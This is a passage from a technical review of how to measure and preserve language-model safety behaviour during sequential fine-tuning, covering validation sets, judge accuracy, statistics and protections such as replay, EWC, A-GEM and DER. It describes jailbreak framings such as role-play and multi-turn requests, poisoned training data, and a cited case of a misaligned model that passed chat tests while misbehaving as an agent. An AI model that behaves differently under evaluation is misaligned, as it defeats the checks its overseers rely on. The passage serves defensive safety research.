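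The same idea applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model learns from its own attempts rather than imitating answers it would be very unlikely to write, so its training includes few examples of the kind that did the most damage in Dolly. One could test this by having the model attempt each problem several times and using the correct attempts for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If safety behaviour survives this as well as it survives reinforcement learning, the source of the answers matters more than the reward.

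## Building a safety validation set and reading it during training

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a model on its own answers damages safety less than fine-tuning it on answers from elsewhere. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca. It then fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than copies trained on the answers supplied with those datasets. The researchers trained five copies on each version of the data because copies that differed only in the random seed (which sets, for example, the order of the examples) could score several points apart on the same safety test. A developer usually watches a single run, so they have to know how much a safety score can vary by chance before treating a drop as a loss of safety behaviour.

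### Choosing the prompts

Shihab and colleagues include four kinds of harmful prompt in their safety validation set: direct requests, indirect requests, role-play and conversations that build up over several turns. For example, a user who wants a phishing email could directly request one that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords, or indirectly ask what such an email would need to contain. In role-play, the user might ask the model to speak as a con artist in a novel and dictate the email. Over several turns, the user could ask how banks write to customers, then request a sample notice, and only at the end request a link to a false login page.

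The set also needs harmless prompts that look like the harmful ones, such as a request for a notice warning customers about phishing. A model that has learned to react to the word "phishing" will refuse that request. Without such prompts, a developer could mistake growing over-refusal for better safety. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of safety data in fine-tuning and found that lower attack success rates generally came with more over-refusal.

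A developer can't protect behaviour that the validation set doesn't cover. If the set contains only direct requests, a model could start complying with harmful requests framed as role-play without any change in the validation scores, and a replay controller that relies on those scores wouldn't replay more safety data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a related case from 2025, in which extra safety training on chat prompts made a misaligned model look fine in chat tests while it still misbehaved as an agent. The validation set for a model that will run commands or use other tools should therefore include tasks that involve using them.

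The range of harms covered also matters, because fine-tuning weakens safety more for some harms than for others. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, which has ten harmful prompts in each of 44 categories. With only ten prompts, one changed answer shifts a category's score by ten percentage points, so it makes more sense to track the benchmark's four broad groups during training: hate speech, potentially inappropriate topics, help with crime, and unqualified advice.

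Testing a hosted model this way can cause trouble with the provider. OpenAI sent Fraser and colleagues a warning about political campaigning partway through their tests of GPT-4o-mini, and they had to leave out ten prompts.

### Judging the answers

People can't read thousands of answers during a training run, so another model usually judges them. Before choosing that model, the developer should decide whether it will check for failure to refuse or for harmful help, because the two are different. Fraser and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models for insults to use against a relative at Easter dinner. One model wrote a remark about the economy and another wrote a list of abuse. The benchmark's judge counted both as fulfilling the request, although a separate tool scored their toxicity at 0.04 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

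Many answers also fall between refusal and compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses five levels: explicit refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations and full compliance. It counts the last three as harmful. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers and then settled their disagreements, but 108 answers were still labelled ambiguous. GPT-4o agreed with the human label on 103 of the other 132, and Llama Guard on 102. The sample deliberately included many answers on which automatic judges had disagreed, so it was harder to label than an ordinary validation set.

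*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports still lower accuracy. Measured against human labels for 6,642 answers, four safety judges did little better than chance on samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45 per cent of the time. Adding judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong label.

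But the people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and should make up most of a safety-tuned model's answers. The result is a good reason to distrust a judge on borderline answers, but it is a poor estimate of the judge's overall accuracy. Kaplan got better results with a simpler question, whether the model refused or complied. The judge matched human and AI reviewers in 71 of 72 cases.

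A judge with a consistent bias can still be useful for comparing checkpoints. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, compares a judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge labelled 43 of 314 safe answers as unsafe and 3 of 186 unsafe answers as safe. With those error rates, a judge would report an attack success rate of about 18 per cent if the true rate were 5 per cent, and about 26 per cent if the true rate rose to 15 per cent. Both reported rates are much too high, but the reported rise of 8.5 points is close to the true rise of 10.

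This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors before and after fine-tuning, which is doubtful when fine-tuning changes how the model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent. After a creative-writing stage, a model might drop its apologies, or put them in front of answers that comply. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tests four open judges on text in different styles and reports missed harms separately from false alarms. A developer can run a smaller version of this test by hand-labelling about a hundred answers from the first checkpoint and another hundred from a late one, including some that the judge marked safe.

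### Validation loss and judged behaviour

A developer can avoid using the judge by calculating the validation loss on reference refusals, which are the intended answers to the harmful prompts. This takes one pass through the model for each prompt and gives the same result every time. Measuring behaviour is slower because the model has to generate a full answer, token by token, before the judge can score it. With random sampling, the answer can also change between attempts.

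The safety validation loss can rise even when the model behaves just as safely. Suppose the reference refusals begin with "I cannot", and fine-tuning on writing makes the model prefer "Sorry, but". If the probability of "I" as the first token drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 1.20, even though the model may be refusing just as often.

The loss can also improve while the model becomes less likely to refuse, which is more dangerous. To calculate the loss on a token, the program supplies the reference refusal up to that point, so the later tokens are easy to predict whether or not the model would have begun that way. In a 50-token refusal, for example, the probability of the first token might fall from 0.95 to 0.40, while the average loss on the other 49 falls from 0.50 to 0.48 because the model has become slightly better at prose. The average loss over the whole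 refusal then falls from 0.491 to 0.489, although the model now starts 60 per cent of its answers differently, and some of those may comply.

Tracking the loss on the first few tokens separately would reveal the second problem, but it would also raise an alarm in the first case. The combined probability of several common refusal openings might be a better measure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends next-token probabilities when a model gives its answer in the first token, because they remove the randomness of sampling. Many refusals nearly fit that description, but the method doesn't suit models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

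Kaplan provides the closest experimental evidence, though he compared a model's behaviour with measurements of its internal activations rather than its loss. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. With 75 per cent harmful answers, the activation measure of power-seeking moved 71 per cent of the way to its value in a model trained only on harmful answers. Yet when asked whether it would take more resources than its task needed, the model gave a good answer only 1.2 points less often than one trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. When Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the gap grew to 30.4 points.

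The internal readings also gave false alarms. Training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards did, without making the model's behaviour worse. Loss on reference refusals probably has the same weakness, because any change in wording affects it. It takes little compute to measure, and developers can best use it to decide when to look at the model's answers.

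In Kaplan's tests with reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training on correct medical advice alone. With reasoning on, it fell by 9 points, too small a drop to distinguish from noise with his 35 prompts. If users can turn reasoning off, the developer has to measure safety with it off too.

### The safety score, attack success rate and final forgetting

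Shihab and colleagues combine the two halves of safety behaviour in one number:

$$S_t = R_t - \gamma\, O_t.$$

Here $S_t$ is the safety score at decision step $t$, $R_t$ is refusal accuracy on harmful prompts, $O_t$ is the rate of over-refusal on harmless ones, and $\gamma$ is the weight on over-refusal. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a gain of 10 points in refusals pays for 20 points more over-refusal:

| Model | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | Score with γ = 0.5 | Score with γ = 1 |
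|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 5% | 77.5 | 75 |
| After | 90% | 25% | 77.5 | 65 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| Refuses nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Few developers would regard the first two models as equally good. Any weight below 1 also gives a model that refuses everything a higher score than one that refuses nothing, which may be right for a model that handles dangerous material and wrong for a general assistant. Developers can choose $\gamma$ by deciding how many extra refusals of harmless prompts they would accept in exchange for one more correct refusal, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. $\gamma$ is the reciprocal of that number, so accepting two gives 0.5 and accepting one half gives 2.

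Shihab and colleagues don't state the value of $\gamma$ they used, and their results for the sequence that starts with safety don't fit the formula. They report a refusal accuracy of 81.2 per cent and a safety score of 85.3. Subtracting a penalty can't raise the score above the refusal accuracy, so the two figures must come from different prompts or different calculations. Recording $R_t$ and $O_t$ separately avoids this confusion and lets the developer recalculate the score if the first choice of $\gamma$ proves unsuitable.

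The attack success rate covers only harmful prompts. For each of three test sets, Zhang and colleagues have the model answer without random sampling and use Llama Guard 3 to label the answers. They divide the number of unsafe answers by the number with a valid label, then average the three rates. Because a model can fail to refuse and still write something harmless, the attack success rate need not equal 100 per cent minus refusal accuracy.

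The developer should report how many answers the model left unfinished, because a test that drops them from the denominator may leave out the cases in which the model was closest to changing its behaviour. After Kaplan trained Qwen on correct medical advice, the model ran out of tokens before answering at least once on 30 per cent of the questions.

Final forgetting measures what the whole sequence of stages costs. Let $A_i(k)$ be the score on task $i$ after stage $k$, and $T$ the number of stages. Shihab and colleagues define it as

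$$\text{FGT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\max\!\Big(0,\ \max_{r \in \{i,\dots,T-1\}} A_i(r) - A_i(T)\Big).$$

Final forgetting is the average drop from each task's best earlier score to its final score, leaving out the last task and counting any improvement as zero. In the running example, suppose the safety score is 88 after the safety stage, 80 after code, 84 after writing and 74 after mathematics, a loss of 14 points from its best. If code has lost 5 points and writing none, final forgetting is 19 divided by 3, or 6.3 points. That is less than half the loss in safety, so the average can't replace a separate safety score.

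Using the best earlier score also biases the forgetting estimate upward. If the true safety score never changed and each of the four readings had a random error of 2.8 points, the formula would still give about 2.9 points of forgetting on average, because it compares the last reading with the highest of the others.

### How small a change the set can detect

An error of that size is quite ordinary. A refusal rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts has a standard error, a measure of its typical distance from the rate on all prompts of the same kind, of

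$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model refuses 80 per cent of 200 prompts, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 74.5 to 85.5 per cent.

Suppose the next reading, on 200 new prompts, is 77 per cent. The difference between the readings has a standard error of about 4.0 points, so a developer can't tell a 3-point fall from chance. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change with a test at the 5 per cent level, the change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. (That this number matches the 2.8 points above is a coincidence.) Solving

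$$0.03 = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

gives about 2,800 prompts for each of the two measurements. With 200, the smallest fall the developer could reliably detect is about 11 points.

Putting the same prompts to both checkpoints reduces this number, because a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Miller gives the standard error of the paired difference as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

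where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 2,800 prompts become about 1,400, and with 0.9 about 280.

Pairing each prompt's answers from before and after fine-tuning helps much less when fine-tuning changes many answers in both directions. Suppose that, out of 200 prompts, the model stops refusing 8 and starts refusing 2. The refusal rate falls by a net 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6. At that rate of change, about 430 prompts would be enough to detect a 3-point fall. If the model instead stops refusing 26 and starts refusing 20, the net fall is the same but the standard error is 3.4.

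Some answers change only because the model samples at random. Averaging the scores of several answers to each prompt reduces this noise. In an example of Miller's where prompts vary evenly in difficulty, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has a standard error of about 4 points, which averaging reduces to 1 to 2 points.

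Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to make the results less variable, because that changes the behaviour being tested. For example, Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, though their Mistral models showed no clear difference.

Formulas that assume independent prompts underestimate the standard error when many prompts are versions of one request. If a developer writes 50 harmful requests and puts each into direct, indirect, role-play and multi-turn form, the set has 200 prompts but might carry little more information than 50. In the worst case, the standard error at 80 per cent refusal is 5.7 points instead of 2.8. Kaplan found that correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so he treats each underlying question,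 with all its paraphrases, as one unit in the statistical analysis.

A null test measures the noise by running the set twice on the unchanged model before fine-tuning begins. Any difference between the runs must come from chance or the equipment. Across 40 model configurations, Kaplan's two runs on the self-interest questions typically differed by about 3 points. One unmodified model's scores also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so testing the checkpoints on the same machine is worthwhile. The judge contributed only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in his comparisons, so adding questions would have improved his precision more than using a better judge, although it wouldn't correct a judge that is consistently wrong.

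Even a perfect measurement of one checkpoint doesn't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73 or 82 per cent of the harmful requests after four passes over Dolly, depending on the seed. Kaplan's repeated fine-tunes agreed within their margins of error, but he repeated only a few of them. A developer can check whether a particular model is still safe by testing it directly, but has to repeat the training with several seeds to claim that one training method preserves safety better than another.

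### How often to measure

Shihab and colleagues measured validation losses every 50 gradient steps, then tried longer intervals and a noisier signal. These are the results on LLaMA-3-8B, averaged over all five task sequences:

| Validation signal | Average accuracy | Final forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Every 50 steps | 66.9 | 8.6 |
| Every 100 steps | 65.8 | 9.5 |
| Every 200 steps | 64.9 | 10.6 |
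| Noisy | 64.4 | 11.2 |

Measuring a quarter as often lowered each score by 2 points, and adding noise lowered them slightly more. Older information may not be the only reason that measuring less often hurt, because the controller chooses a new mixture at each measurement and so also made fewer adjustments. The paper doesn't report how much noise was added or any safety scores for these runs. The results suggest that measuring more often isn't worthwhile if it makes each reading much noisier, but they don't show how often to measure safety.

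A developer who can judge only a limited number of answers has to choose between measuring often and measuring precisely. Suppose each of four stages takes 300 steps and the validation set has 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Measuring behaviour every 50 steps means 24 readings and 9,600 answers to generate and judge. With the same number of answers, the developer could use 1,600 prompts every 200 steps, which would halve the standard error. Validation loss takes little enough compute to calculate every 50 steps in either case, and a sudden rise in it would be a good reason to judge a batch of answers early.

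Frequent readings also produce more false alarms. If each of 24 readings had an independent 5 per cent chance of showing a significant fall when nothing had changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71 per cent. Readings on the same prompts are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent. Before stopping a run or changing the data, the developer can measure the same checkpoint again with new answers and a second group of prompts. Those prompts should not come from the final safety test, which must not be used for any decision during training.

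## Protections to try before learning a reward

Once a developer can measure safety behaviour during training, the next step is to find the protection that keeps it steady with the fewest resources. Changing the training settings takes only some extra runs. Replay requires suitable safety examples, and more elaborate methods also need extra computation at every training step or a second copy of the model.

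### Training settings

Much of the safety loss may come from poorly chosen fine-tuning settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with the settings Qi and colleagues used in 2023, then looked for better ones. On 520 harmful prompts, the attack success rate fell from 16.0 per cent with the old settings to 4.6 per cent with the best new ones.

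Kim and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the data and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before changing the weights. Smaller learning rates and larger batches made the model safer, as Qi and colleagues had found, and so did more accumulation. A model that learns more slowly might look safe only because it has changed less, so Kim and colleagues gave the slower-learning models more passes. On MT-Bench, where another model rates the quality of answers from 1 to 10, the safer model scored 4.89 and the original one 4.46.

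They suggest that refusals survive only within a fairly small region around the safety-tuned weights, and that large, noisy steps are more likely to push the weights out of it. Adding random noise to the weights gave some support for this. At a certain noise level the model lost its safety behaviour, while its general usefulness declined only slowly.

The improvement was smaller in other cases. When Llama was trained on Alpaca instead of Dolly, the best settings cut its attack success rate from 18.5 to 8.1 per cent. The table shows the results for three models after training on Dolly. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the score on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The last column gives the results for the averaging method described in the next subsection.

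| Model | Default settings | Best settings | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0 / 80.5 | 4.6 / 74.8 | 2.5 / 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 / 88.6 | 13.3 / 80.0 | 3.1 / 87.6 |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0 / 82.9 | 18.3 / 77.6 | 1.5 / 78.6 |

The best settings lowered the score on harmless prompts by 5 to 9 points, so some of the gain in safety may come from over-refusal. Results also depended on which harmful prompts were used. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts are designed to get around a model's refusals, Llama's attack success rate fell only from 57.5 to 48.9 per cent. The main figures come from keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase on a list that includes "illegal" and "Hello!". An answer that included the words "hacking is illegal" and then explained how to do it would count as safe.

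Trying several settings requires a validation set and a few extra runs. Kim and colleagues needed about 45 minutes on two graphics cards for each pass over Dolly. The first run may show that no protection is necessary. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, none of the 520 harmful prompts succeeded.

The main difficulty is that gentler training can reduce task performance. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, for three models on seven tasks. Accuracy improved on most tasks, but the loss of safety also grew substantially. A developer who chooses the learning rate by task accuracy alone would therefore tend to pick the higher, less safe rate. If attack success is still too high at the lowest learning rate that teaches the task, changing the settings isn't enough. This is more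 likely when the model starts with weak protections. Zhang and colleagues' Mistral model, which answered 65.5 per cent of one set of harmful prompts before fine-tuning, lost much of its remaining safety behaviour even at the lower rate.

### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues also kept a running average of the model's weights during training and used the averaged model at the end. After each step the program updates the average:

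$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current set of weights, $\bar\theta_t$ is the average, and $\eta$ is the share of each new average that comes from the old one. The average starts at the safety-tuned weights and is meant to stay near them. Without any safety data, attack success fell to 2.7 per cent on Dolly and 3.1 per cent on Alpaca, compared with 4.8 and 9.8 per cent when safety examples were replayed.

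These are very good results, but the formula doesn't explain them. The paper gives $\eta$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. At 0.25, the original weights make up a quarter of the average after one step and about a millionth after ten, so the average is almost identical to the latest weights. For the original weights to make up half of it after 1,000 steps, $\eta$ would have to be about 0.9993. Perhaps each new step started from the averaged weights, but then the formula only shortens every step by a quarter. Anyone using the method should check the code before relying on the equation.

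A simpler version is to average the weights of the finished model with those of the safety-tuned model it started from. Kim and colleagues tried this too, and found that attack success fell as the safety-tuned model's share of the average grew, while general usefulness stayed relatively steady. The method requires a saved copy of the safety-tuned weights and no further training.

Too much averaging reduces the model's skill. With $\eta$ at 0.4, attack success was zero, but the MT-Bench score dropped from 4.46 to 3.29. In the sequence of safety, code, writing and mathematics, averaging the final model with the one from the safety stage would also undo part of what the model learned about code and writing. The developer would have to average after every stage, or test all the skills again at the end.

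### Four methods from continual learning

The most useful comparison of the more elaborate methods comes from Alssum and colleagues. They safety-tuned the base version of LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it, in separate runs, on school mathematics (GSM8K), classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST2), and Python programming.

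**Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** makes it costly to change the weights that matter most for safety:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2.$$

Before fine-tuning, the program estimates each weight's Fisher information $F_i$, which measures how sensitive the safety loss is to that weight. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty to the loss for every weight that has moved from its safety-tuned value. With the penalty strength $\lambda$ set to 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss if $F_i$ is 10, but only 0.0005 if $F_i$ is 0.1. The method uses the safety data once, to estimate the $F_i$. After that, computing the penalty requires only the $F_i$ and the safety-tuned weights.

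**Learning without forgetting (LwF)** compares the model with a frozen copy of its safety-tuned version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{safe}}(x)\rVert^2\big].$$

For each task prompt $x$, both models compute their last hidden state $h$, the list of numbers from which a model calculates the probabilities of the next token. The loss grows with the squared distance between the two lists. The method needs no safety data, but every prompt has to go through a second model. It also compares the models only on prompts in the task data. If those are all programming exercises, the loss doesn't directly measure how the model processes a request for malware.

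**Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM)** is a form of gradient projection. At each step, the program computes one gradient on the task and another on a batch of stored safety examples. If their dot product is zero or positive, the step goes ahead unchanged. If it is negative, the program removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}.$$

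In the earlier example of gradient conflict, the safety gradient is $(-1, 2)$ and the task gradient is $(3, 1)$. Their dot product is $-1$ and the squared length of the safety gradient is 5, so the corrected gradient is $(3, 1) + \tfrac{1}{5}(-1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4)$. Its dot product with the safety gradient is zero, and the step still achieves 98 per cent of the original improvement on the task.

This protects the safety loss only approximately, because it ignores curvature and uses one batch of stored examples at a time. AdamW also rescales the steps, which can bring back some of the conflict.

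**Dark experience replay (DER)** stores safety prompts together with the safety-tuned model's logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. During fine-tuning, the program replays these examples and penalises any change in the scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2\big].$$

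$\mathcal{B}$ is the set of stored examples, $z$ the stored logits and $f_\theta(x)$ the current model's logits. Ordinary replay trains the model towards one written refusal. DER also preserves how likely the model was to choose other words, so if it opened some refusals with "I cannot" and others with "Sorry", it should still do both. But storing the logits takes up space. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, 250 refusals of 100 tokens each require 800 million numbers, or 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes each.

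### Results on clean and poisoned data

Alssum and colleagues tested the methods on clean task data and on poisoned data, in which a tenth of the examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. Each cell shows the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, followed by task accuracy, both as percentages.

| Method | Maths, clean | Maths, poisoned | Reviews, clean | Reviews, poisoned | Python, clean | Python, poisoned |
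|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 / 24.8 | 76.7 / 22.4 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 46.4 / 20.7 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | – | 1.6 / 92.2 | – | 8.7 / 8.5 | – |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 | 4.3 / 18.3 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 16.6 / 20.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 0.4 / 20.7 | 6.8 / 17.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 2.3 / 20.8 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 0.5 / 18.9 | 1.7 / 19.5 |

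On clean data, A-GEM and DER both prevented nearly all successful attacks. A-GEM did slightly better on the tasks, but most of the differences in accuracy are too small to mean much. The mathematics scores come from 500 problems, so their standard error is nearly two points. On HumanEval, the Python test, the gap between 18.9 and 20.7 per cent is only three problems. EWC's drop to 8.5 per cent is large enough to be meaningful, and EWC also left mathematics almost unprotected.

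The methods differed more on poisoned data. A-GEM's attack success rate rose to between 7 and 17 per cent, probably because training on a harmful answer directly opposes the safety gradient. DER's rate stayed below 6 per cent, and was 4.8 per cent even when Alssum and colleagues increased the harmful share of the mathematics data to 30 per cent.

The results for LwF look suspicious. Its attack success rates on clean and poisoned data are the same to the decimal for all three tasks, and so are two of its three accuracies. On the mathematics data, the attack success rate jumps from 2.7 to 55.6 per cent when the harmful share goes from 10 to 20 per cent. The figures for clean and poisoned data may have got mixed up, so a provider that accepts customers' data shouldn't rely on LwF without repeating the test.

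DER's advantage over ordinary replay is fairly modest. Alssum and colleagues also tested SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the task data. On the poisoned datasets, its attack success rates were 5.8 per cent for mathematics, 6.4 per cent for reviews and 7.2 per cent for Python, and its task accuracy was at least as good as DER's. They didn't report results for SafeInstr on clean data. Ordinary replay is the better one to try first because it comes close to DER and requires only a change to the training data. DER is worth adding if the remaining attacks matter.

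A small number of examples may be enough. The standard number was 5 per cent of the task data, or 250 examples for mathematics. Using 50 instead raised DER's attack success rate on the poisoned mathematics data only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent.

Replay can come with over-refusal. After training on the poisoned data, the models with DER refused 9 to 16 per cent of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with about 1 per cent for the unprotected models and 1 to 3 per cent for LwF. DER's stored examples were all harmful prompts with refusals, which probably contributed. The safety data also contained 5,000 harmless prompts with normal answers, and replaying some of those is an obvious fix to try. We don't know how often the safety-tuned model refused harmless prompts before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether DER increased over-refusal or preserved what was already there.

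All these runs had two stages, safety tuning and then one task. That matches a provider that fine-tunes a model once for a customer, but it doesn't show how the methods would behave in a longer sequence. A-GEM, for example, compares the new task's gradient with the average gradient of everything in memory. Suppose the memory holds equal numbers of safety and code examples, and the gradient for a new writing task has a dot product of $-1$ with the safety gradient and $+3$ with the code gradient. The average is $+1$, so A-GEM leaves the writing gradient unchanged, and the training step raises the safety loss. With DER, either the number of stored examples must grow with each stage, or fewer can be kept from each earlier stage.

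### When the original safety data are not public

Replay is harder for a company that starts from an open-weight model and doesn't have the original safety data. The company could use public safety datasets instead, but some of them worsen the loss of safety. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) proposes having the model generate its own safety examples.

Their program tells the model that it once refused a request on some topic, such as theft, and asks it to repeat that request. It then writes the first words of the model's reply, so that the model continues by writing the request. Doing this 512 times for each of 38 topics gives about 19,500 requests. The program removes the most and least predictable requests, near-duplicates and anything off the topic, then has the model answer the rest.

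Another model, WildGuard, identifies the unsafe answers. For each one, the program prompts the original model again, adding that the request is harmful and that it should refuse, and replaces the unsafe answer with the new refusal. If there are enough of these corrected examples, they make up half of the replayed data. The whole procedure takes about 13 minutes on one H100 graphics card, and later tasks can reuse the examples.

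Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks, with safety examples making up a tenth of the data. The table shows the average percentage of answers that WildGuard labelled harmful.

| Data | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.6 | 3.7 | 12.4 | 37.3 |
| Task data only | 1.0 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 45.5 |
| With BeaverTails | 14.0 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 43.4 |
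| With Aegis | 2.5 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| With original safety data | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| With GR-SAP | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10.7 | 13.7 |

BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets. GR-SAP improved safety in all four models and kept most task accuracies within a point of their values without it. Mistral was less stable. Its average accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to, fell from 82.4 to 73.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points across three runs. When results vary this much between seeds, a developer should look at individual runs before trusting the average.

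The results offer less support for the claim that generated examples can replace the original ones. Fang and colleagues could test this only on OLMo 2, the one model whose safety data are public. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised its harmful answers by less than half a point, so there was little damage to prevent.

Correcting the unsafe answers seems to matter more than replaying the examples. For Llama 3, replaying the generated examples without filtering gave 5.9 per cent harmful answers, only slightly better than the 6.3 per cent with no safety data. Leaving out the unsafe answers gave 5.0 per cent, and replacing them with refusals gave 0.6 per cent. Llama 3 ended up safer than before fine-tuning, so GR-SAP works partly as additional safety tuning, which is useful but changes the model's behaviour as well as preserving it.

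It might also increase over-refusal, which Fang and colleagues didn't measure. They describe as a failure one answer in which Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Training the model to refuse that request could make it worse at ordinary fiction. WildGuard also both chose the answers to correct and judged the finished models, so the test would miss any harmful answers that WildGuard consistently fails to recognise. Testing with harmless prompts and a second judge would deal with both problems.

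### Choosing which safety examples to replay

Zhang and colleagues found similar damage from BeaverTails, even with only one safety example for every 100 task examples. Adding BeaverTails raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 20.2 to 59.2 per cent, averaged over seven tasks. One supposedly safe answer in the dataset helps to explain the increase. The prompt asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the answer mentions a friend who likes eating bugs, then starts to suggest the easiest way to do it. Llama 3 already refused this request, so training on the dataset's answer would teach it to comply.

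DataRx, their selection method, looks for examples whose answer is a clearer refusal than the one the model would give. It begins with 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers to the same kinds of request. The program passes them through the model and calculates, at each layer $l$, the average internal state for the refusals, $C_r^l$, and for the harmful answers, $C_c^l$. It then scores a new example $d$, with internal state $h^l(d)$, by which average it resembles more:

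$$s^l(d) = \cos\big(h^l(d), C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(d), C_c^l\big).$$

The cosine is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Averaging $s^l$ over all the layers gives a refusal score $R$. For each candidate prompt, the program calculates this score for the dataset's answer and for the model's own answer, then takes the difference:

$$\text{score}_i = R(\text{dataset's answer}) - R(\text{model's answer}).$$

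DataRx keeps only harmful prompts paired with refusals, and selects those where the dataset's response scores furthest above the model's own. When asked how to deface Mount Rushmore, the model gave an answer that the paper describes as containing harmful suggestions. That answer had a refusal score of $-0.10$ and the dataset's refusal scored 0.14, so the difference was 0.24 and the example ranked near the top. The difference for the insect example was $-0.27$, because the model's answer was better than the dataset's.

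The average attack success rates over the seven tasks were as follows:

| Safety data | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random examples | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by type of harm | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random examples | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, refusals balanced by type of harm | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
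| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of examples within it. Random examples from Aegis beat the best selection from BeaverTails for two of the three models. With Aegis, keeping only refusals and balancing the types of harm achieved much of the benefit without access to the model's internal states. A developer can start with this filtering and read about a hundred examples, which should reveal answers like the one about insects.

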